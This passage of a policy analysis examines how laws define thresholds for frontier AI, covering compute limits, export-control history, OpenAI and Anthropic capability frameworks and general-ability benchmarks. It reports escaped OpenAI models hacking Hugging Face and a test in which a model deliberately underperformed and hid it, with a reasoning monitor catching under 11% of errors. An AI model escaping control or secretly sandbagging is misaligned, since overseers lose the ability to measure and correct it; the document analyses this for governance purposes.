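Published counts of models above the EU's compute threshold differ. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 to the research group Epoch AI. A month later, its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* reported more than 30, also from Epoch's data. The second figure is much more plausible, because Epoch had already counted over 30 by June 2025. The true number is probably well above 30 by now.

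Far fewer models have passed 10^26 operations. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used four to five times that amount, which made it one of the first. Current counts of models above this threshold are scarce, partly because the leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to infer compute from chips, training time and prices.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also considers a relative threshold covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A relative threshold would fit the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities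 better than a fixed number does. However, developers could not be sure where the threshold was, because it would depend on a competitor's run that might be secret.

### Where the count goes wrong

Algorithmic progress is the best-known problem with compute thresholds. The draft superintelligence agreement relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, what took 10^26, California's threshold, about 25 months earlier.

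Distillation lets a developer transfer much of a large model's ability into a small one. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data with the large model, including data the developer throws away, but not the compute that trained the large model. For example, training a dense model of 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If the developer generated one trillion of those tokens with a dense model of 2 trillion parameters, at about two operations per parameter per token, the data would take another 4 × 10^24, and the total would be below the EU's threshold. If the developer generated ten tokens for every one it kept, the data alone would take 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model would be over the threshold. Publishing all the generated data would bring the model back under, because the guidelines would no longer count the compute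 used to generate it, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts, can add a lot of ability with little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 used about $294,000 of chip time, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million it gave for V3's main training run. The score on a hard mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 39% to 80%. A company that did the same to another developer's published model would normally have no provider duties under EU law, because those duties apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that does this to its own model must count the added compute towards the model's total, but an extra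 5% will rarely take a model past the threshold.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model with two amounts of compute. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles with the smaller amount and 87.5% with 172 times as much, using the same trained parameters. Training compute is also the same whether one copy of a model runs or a thousand copies work together.

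Because of these methods, the newest models are less likely to come from the largest training runs. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was better at most tasks. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute alone would have placed GPT-4.5 higher.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold in response depends on what the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover models at the frontier, as the EU's definition implies, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, whose compute has grown roughly fourfold a year. A threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, when the EU's negotiators agreed the Act, would now be about 6 × 10^26. If the law is meant to cover models that can do some particular harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen,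 the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of three a year, the threshold would now be about 4 × 10^23, lower than the first figure by a factor of more than 1,700. A fixed threshold serves neither purpose, because over time it covers more ordinary models and misses more small, capable ones. Much of the argument about whether 10^25 is "outdated" assumes the first purpose, and someone worried about pathogens could fairly object that the EU's threshold is already too high.

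### A filter or a verdict

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds, provided legislators use them as a first filter. They consider compute the best single measure currently available for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because it tracks risk to some degree, developers can calculate it cheaply and early, and outsiders can check it. They think tests of a model's capabilities, rather than its training compute, should determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

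A compute threshold can work despite many false alarms if each one leads only to a notification and some testing. The hundreds of thousands of small developers whose models are far below the threshold never have to test anything. The more serious weakness is that the threshold misses risky models trained with less compute. The EU can designate these models as posing systemic risk, but only after someone notices them.

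Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She considers the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and changing fast, and doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the difference in size suggests. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but it trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the approximation above it used about five times as much compute. A fivefold error is still large, since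 California's threshold is ten times the EU's.

Hooker mainly recommends thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want legislators to be able to adjust thresholds and combine them with other metrics, so they disagree with Hooker less about how to design a good law than about how much harm a bad one does. The EU combines a presumption based on compute with the Commission's power to designate models, which is fairly close to the filter Heim and Koessler defend, provided the Commission uses its powers. Hooker's criticism applies with more force to California and New York, where the compute threshold is final. It is strongest against bills and draft treaties that stop development at a given compute level, because they use compute to decide what to prohibit rather than what to examine further, which neither Heim nor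 Koessler defends.

### The export-control precedent

The United States has regulated technology by its computing speed for decades. From the 1990s it restricted exports of powerful computers using "composite theoretical performance", a formula that estimated a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996, exporting a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia required a licence. Ordinary computers soon reached such speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4, a desktop for designers and home users, as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. The government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

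Raising the MTOPS threshold didn't fix the problems with the metric. In December 2000 the audit office of the US Congress judged the export control system ineffective, in part because a buyer could link many permitted machines to match the performance of a forbidden one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new formula, "adjusted peak performance", which gave more weight to the vector processors used in scientific supercomputers.

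The controls on AI chips went through the same process faster. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had slower connections, and sold it legally in China. A year later the government dropped the connection limit and added one on performance density, which is processing power divided by chip area. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips instead of a large one.

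The EU adopted similar measures later. Since 2025 it has controlled chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. From 20 November 2026 it also controls data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores about 15,800. The AI Act, by contrast, counts operations regardless of their precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach 10^25 operations in about half the chip time.

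Officials could fix the export rules this often because they controlled both the metric and the threshold, and because manufacturers kept revealing gaps by selling products the rules didn't cover. AI developers don't necessarily reveal gaps this way. A model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold looks like any other model below it, so regulators may first learn that the threshold is in the wrong place from what the model can do.

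## Lists of dangerous capabilities as legal thresholds

A legal threshold can list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, or evading attempts to shut it down, instead of relying on the word "superintelligence" or the number of operations used in training. A model could meet this kind of threshold even if it were very bad at most human work, and outperforming people at harmless tasks would not count toward it.

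California's SB 53 already contains such a list. Its compute threshold decides which developers the law covers, but their main duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

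- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law doesn't specify how to test for "expert-level" help or the ability to evade control. It leaves that to the large developers, so the thresholds used in practice are in documents those companies write.

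### From a sentence to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model, and the baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved forward each year, every new model would be compared with its predecessor and might appear to add little.

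OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports test results for Astra, which was released in September 2026, and shows how the company turned that sentence into a decision. OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. It assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge of why an experiment has failed. It then chose four sets of questions that test that skill and gave each a cut-off. Three cut-offs are roughly the score of an expert in the 80th percentile, and the fourth, for unwritten knowledge, is the score of the experts' most common answers.

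| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the cut-off and treated Astra as High. Only two were above it on the raw scores. The third was the test of unwritten knowledge, where Astra declined to answer many questions and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might still get at, but it also means that a model can score above the cut-off by refusing to answer.

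No rule sets how many of the four results are enough. The framework calls the cut-offs "indicative", and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them with other evidence in a "holistic judgment" before the company's leadership decides. The cut-offs for Critical in biology are even less firm. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to set a threshold for tests such as predicting how mutations change a human protein, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell below all four cut-offs.

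The tests in the table measure whether a model can answer questions about failed experiments, but the threshold is about whether a novice could carry out the experiments with the model's help. None of the tests has a novice do laboratory work, so construct validity is in doubt here, as it was with THC.

### How a company's threshold acquires legal force

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The state doesn't set the thresholds, but a developer that doesn't follow its own framework is violating state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

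The first public dispute came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate on their own for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

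The dispute is about how to read a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risk from each ability, and the next lists "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and doesn't mention autonomy. The safeguards column alone supports the Midas Project's position, provided OpenAI's own staff were using the model on a large scale. OpenAI reads the columns together, so a safeguard doesn't apply when the risk beside it is absent. The words "risk-specific" in the heading give that reading some support, but a company that meant to attach a condition to a safeguard would normally write it next to the safeguard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy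 group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading also makes the question depend on a second ability, long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it has no definitive way to assess. It relies on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Even the cyber rating was uncertain, since the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High.

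The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. A legislature that wanted to require more would have to write some of the plan itself, or at least decide who interprets it when a table is ambiguous.

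OpenAI has since separated its legal commitments from its own policy by designating a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, under SB 53. The new framework uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, whereas the 2025 Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework's section on safety measures bars deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but does not require OpenAI to halt development. The stricter promise is therefore outside the framework OpenAI designates under SB 53, although the law also forbids materially misleading statements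 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### What the European code adds

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, has stricter requirements than SB 53 for how thresholds are defined. Signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for, among other things, weak elicitation, which means that testing failed to bring out a model's best performance. They must also estimate when they will pass the highest tier that any of their models has reached.

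Companies still choose the level of risk they accept. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to fix the tiers in advance, so they can't loosen them just before a release. This is probably the code's most useful contribution. Companies may set their thresholds too high, but a threshold they could move after seeing the results wouldn't constrain them.

The code requires measurable tiers for four risks, but they are hard to define for some of them. One of the four is harmful manipulation, such as large-scale influence operations. OpenAI's published summary has a heading for this risk but no tiers, and says that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before release. The summary describes its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement.

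### The definitions in the June 2026 discussion draft

A federal bill could replace this patchwork. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, borrows much of SB 53's wording, including the compute threshold, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the list of three dangers. It also makes small changes to that wording that would matter a good deal.

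SB 53 refers to "expert-level" help with weapons, and the draft refers to help "that is not publicly available". The draft's test is easier to apply, since an investigator can search for what the public already has, but its result depends on what other companies release. If a developer published a downloadable model that gave detailed help with a pathogen, the same help from any other model would arguably be publicly available and no longer meet the definition. SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting information as public if it is available only from other foundation models. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also avoids it.

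The draft defines incidents much more broadly than California law does. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The draft drops that condition and adds any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase would include every time a user persuaded a chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

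Independent organisations would audit developers and assess whether their measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines these as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of the size and probability of both. An auditor can check whether a model wrote a working exploit, but to apply this definition the auditor would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. This brings back the difficulty that a list of dangers was meant to remove, because two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

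### Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattack

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Hardened systems are ones whose makers have added defences beyond the usual.

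On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

The weakest part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. OpenAI thinks memorisation may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw in the same software, which it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

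The more persuasive evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

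Results from Irregular, an outside security company, match the threshold less clearly. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The mismatch may be partly because Irregular tested without access to the public internet, or because it used a stricter definition of "hardened".

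On this evidence, OpenAI probably applied a lower threshold than its own wording requires, since one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. That is easy to defend as a safety decision, but it would be weak proof of an element of a crime, because the defence could cite Irregular's finding. OpenAI may also have had a self-interested reason to read the threshold generously. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports a Business Insider journalist's complaint that OpenAI gets to advertise its models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

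In response to its finding that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted copies of the model, and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. But OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra two days after announcing the finding.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for biology

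Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the lower threshold, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic has placed successive models between the two thresholds with varying confidence. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted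 that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

One reason for doubt is that Anthropic assessed all three of these models within about six months. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic judges whether a model can stand in for a leading expert mostly through studies that people have to run. Such studies take much longer than automated tests.

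*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), the best-known human study of the lower threshold, has the same problem. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks imitated producing a virus from its genetic code. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

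This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, even though such models were already beating specialists on written troubleshooting questions. That is a reason not to read too much into scores like those in the table above. It is weaker evidence that AI gave no help. With only nine successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than not. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and pooling the tasks gave an estimated success rate about 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

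The trial cannot show how much a late-2026 model would help, because the models have changed and people's skill in using them probably has too. It also provides no evidence about CB-2, since all participants were novices and CB-2 concerns work only a few experts can do. A regulator could order a new trial for each major model, but the results would usually arrive after the developer had replaced that model.

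### Dangers off the list and lines that move

Despite these problems, a list of dangerous abilities is much easier for a court to apply than the term "superintelligence". Whether Astra broke into a particular browser without human help is a question of fact. People can still argue about "many" and "hardened", but a drafter could replace those words with a number and a list of products.

A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the abilities its drafters thought of and could measure. OpenAI tracks an ability under its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure it. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons and long-range autonomy to a category for further research. Long-range autonomy is the ability at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

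An incident can also fall outside a law that lists the danger involved. The hack of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models in July 2026 looks like the autonomous cyberattack listed in California's SB 53, but it triggered no duty under the law, according to The Next Web. Apart from one provision on models that deceive their developers, SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the June discussion draft, the escape would probably have counted as a loss of control even without any injury.

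Evading control is the hardest of the listed abilities to test, because a model that has it might also be able to hide it. OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to attack a decoy, a monitor that could also see its actions caught it every time. Astra did these things on instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security rules on its own. But a model that could secretly underperform could stay below any threshold that depends on test scores.

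Companies can also relax their own commitments. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI admits the change, keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. While that document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, such a reduction would have complied with the law.

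The companies differ most in how they handle uncertainty. OpenAI has declared thresholds met when it could not rule them out, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but still added protections against novel weapons. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds for such cases. According to the summary *RSP Evaluations*, Anthropic had already moved away from all-or-nothing thresholds and towards overall assessments of risk in the February 2026 version of its safety policy.

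The two approaches may protect the public about equally well, but a law that imposed a duty on models that reach the threshold would cover OpenAI's model and not Anthropic's, even if the two were equally capable and the evidence equally doubtful. A legislature could remove the difference by starting the duty when a developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability. That rule would suit a duty to add safeguards but not a ban backed by prison, because the prosecution has to prove that the model had the capability.

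## Benchmark scores and scales of general ability

A score for general ability might cover an ability that a list of dangerous capabilities misses because its drafters failed to imagine it. The EU AI Act, with its "high-impact capabilities", and the Sanders-Casar bill, with its comparison between a system and people, both come close to requiring such a score. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one, ranging from a formula that no computer can evaluate to an index that a research group updates as test results come in.

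### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's score, which adds up an agent's results in every environment a computer could simulate, is the most general of these proposals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and write it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent π is any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a chess game or an exam. The expected reward V never exceeds 1. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in K, the length of the shortest program that describes it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

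The weights are necessary because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decision-making but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

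The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Legg and Hutter's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the formula gives it a tiny weight. A crude learner that tracks the results of its actions and usually repeats whatever worked best would score higher, because it picks up simple patterns almost everywhere. This is a reasonable way to rank general intelligence, but a program that could only break into power grids would also score close to zero.

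K makes the score impossible to compute. To prove that a description is the shortest, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can identify which. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians usually ignore, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

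Researchers have built computable tests related to the universal intelligence measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated agents' scores on the measure by running them in a random sample of short programs. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test for systems beyond human level and grades difficulty with a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. These tests produce actual scores, but it is unclear why success in abstract puzzles should determine whether a model falls under a ban.

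*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with colleagues mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the formula mainly to support the claim that intelligence is a continuum that extends well beyond the human level. The paper acknowledges that the choice of language may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for ours.

### A percentage of a well-educated adult

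Psychologists measure general ability by giving people a range of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machines. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. It tests ten domains of ability drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

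| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This is much closer to a legal test than the universal formula is. The list of domains also predates the argument about AI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts as a strength that a company cannot pass by excelling in only a favourable subset of them. But the paper also finds that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

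Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. Doubling the weight of the three memory domains lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 50, while doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and mathematics instead raises it to 66. If a statute set its threshold at 60, the choice of weights would determine whether GPT-5 met it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up points also lets strength in one domain hide a total lack of ability in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that earns 9 points for speed and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90 and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would avoid this problem, but a single zero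 makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

The total score is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A system that could only read and write would lose all the points for vision and hearing and most of those for working memory, so it could not score above 72 even if it outperformed every scientist. The scale also stops at 100 and therefore cannot test for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer pandemics and AI that can attack infrastructure as categories separate from AGI, and they note that some strategically relevant kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

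The framework describes tasks, such as recalling a film that the tester showed the system last weekend, and graders test systems on them with the best material available. Developers cannot easily train for the test because it has no fixed questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at their own estimates, and a court would need a rule for choosing between scores of 57 and 62.

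### The study for the European Commission

The EU has commissioned a method that relies on fixed tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 without endorsing it. The method reduces a model's results on several benchmarks to one score and compares that score with a reference model's. It works as follows:

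1. The regulator chooses varied benchmarks of general ability that are public, widely accepted, cheap to run and still hard enough to separate the best models. The study suggests six. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, GPQA-diamond very hard science, MATH-level-5 competition mathematics and HumanEval short programming tasks. The other two, in shortened form, are SWE-bench Verified, which has models repair real software, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.
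2. The regulator runs many models on every benchmark. The study's example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models.
3. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so that an easy test and a hard one are on the same footing.
4. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, that sum describes something like general ability.
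5. It calculates the same weighted sum for any new model.
6. It compares the result with the score of a reference model that it considers to be on the borderline.

In the example, the study multiplies each benchmark score, written as a fraction of 1, by a weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

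The study took OpenAI's GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference model, which put the line at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models were on or above it. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (the line) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
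| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

The combined score accounted for 69% of the variation between models, so it is a fair but incomplete summary. The four benchmarks had nearly equal influence on the score after the study put them on the same scale. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that a simple average would rank models in much the same way and be easier to explain.

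They also removed benchmarks and models to test the ranking, and judged the method robust enough for practical purposes. Without MMLU-Pro, only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models change places. But changes in a few particular pairs can matter for a legal threshold. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is so close to GPT-4o that about three or four more correct answers among GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would put it ahead. Dropping HumanEval and keeping the weights of the other three benchmarks would do the same, and the study suggests that HumanEval may no longer separate the best models.

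Hobbhahn and colleagues present the data as a proof of concept with "many known failures". DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, ranked third from last because it repeatedly reached its text limit before giving an answer. The table also lists a small 2023 model, Llama 2 7B, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, just above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score may be one of the missing entries that the study filled in with statistical estimates. Such errors also affect other models' scores, because the weights are calculated from the whole table.

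To save money, the study proposes skipping the remaining tests for any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 would have skipped them because of its faulty result. A developer could produce a similar result on purpose to escape the law, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score. They would also use the regulator's result if the regulator got much better performance with the same method. They expect a low score to embarrass a company in front of its customers, but that deterrent will weaken as a legal benchmark ages, since a company can fail an old test quietly and advertise its results on a new one.

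### Two models, three tests and one line

In the simpler version of the method, the regulator can weight each benchmark by how important it thinks that benchmark is. The scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show why the weights can matter. Suppose a regulator uses MMLU-Pro, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, and again sets the threshold at GPT-4o's score.

With equal weights, Qwen scores (0.714 + 0.603 + 0.823) ÷ 3 = 0.713 and GPT-4o scores 0.704. Qwen is over the line.

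If the regulator gives competition mathematics only 20%, because few users need it, and gives knowledge and programming 40% each, Qwen scores 0.4 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 0.603 + 0.4 × 0.823 = 0.735, which is under the line, and GPT-4o scores 0.750.

Both sets of weights are defensible. If the regulator chose between them after seeing the scores, a company disadvantaged by the choice could fairly complain, so the rules would have to fix the weights beforehand. Principal component analysis takes the choice away from officials, but the weights then depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

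### Linking tests of different difficulty

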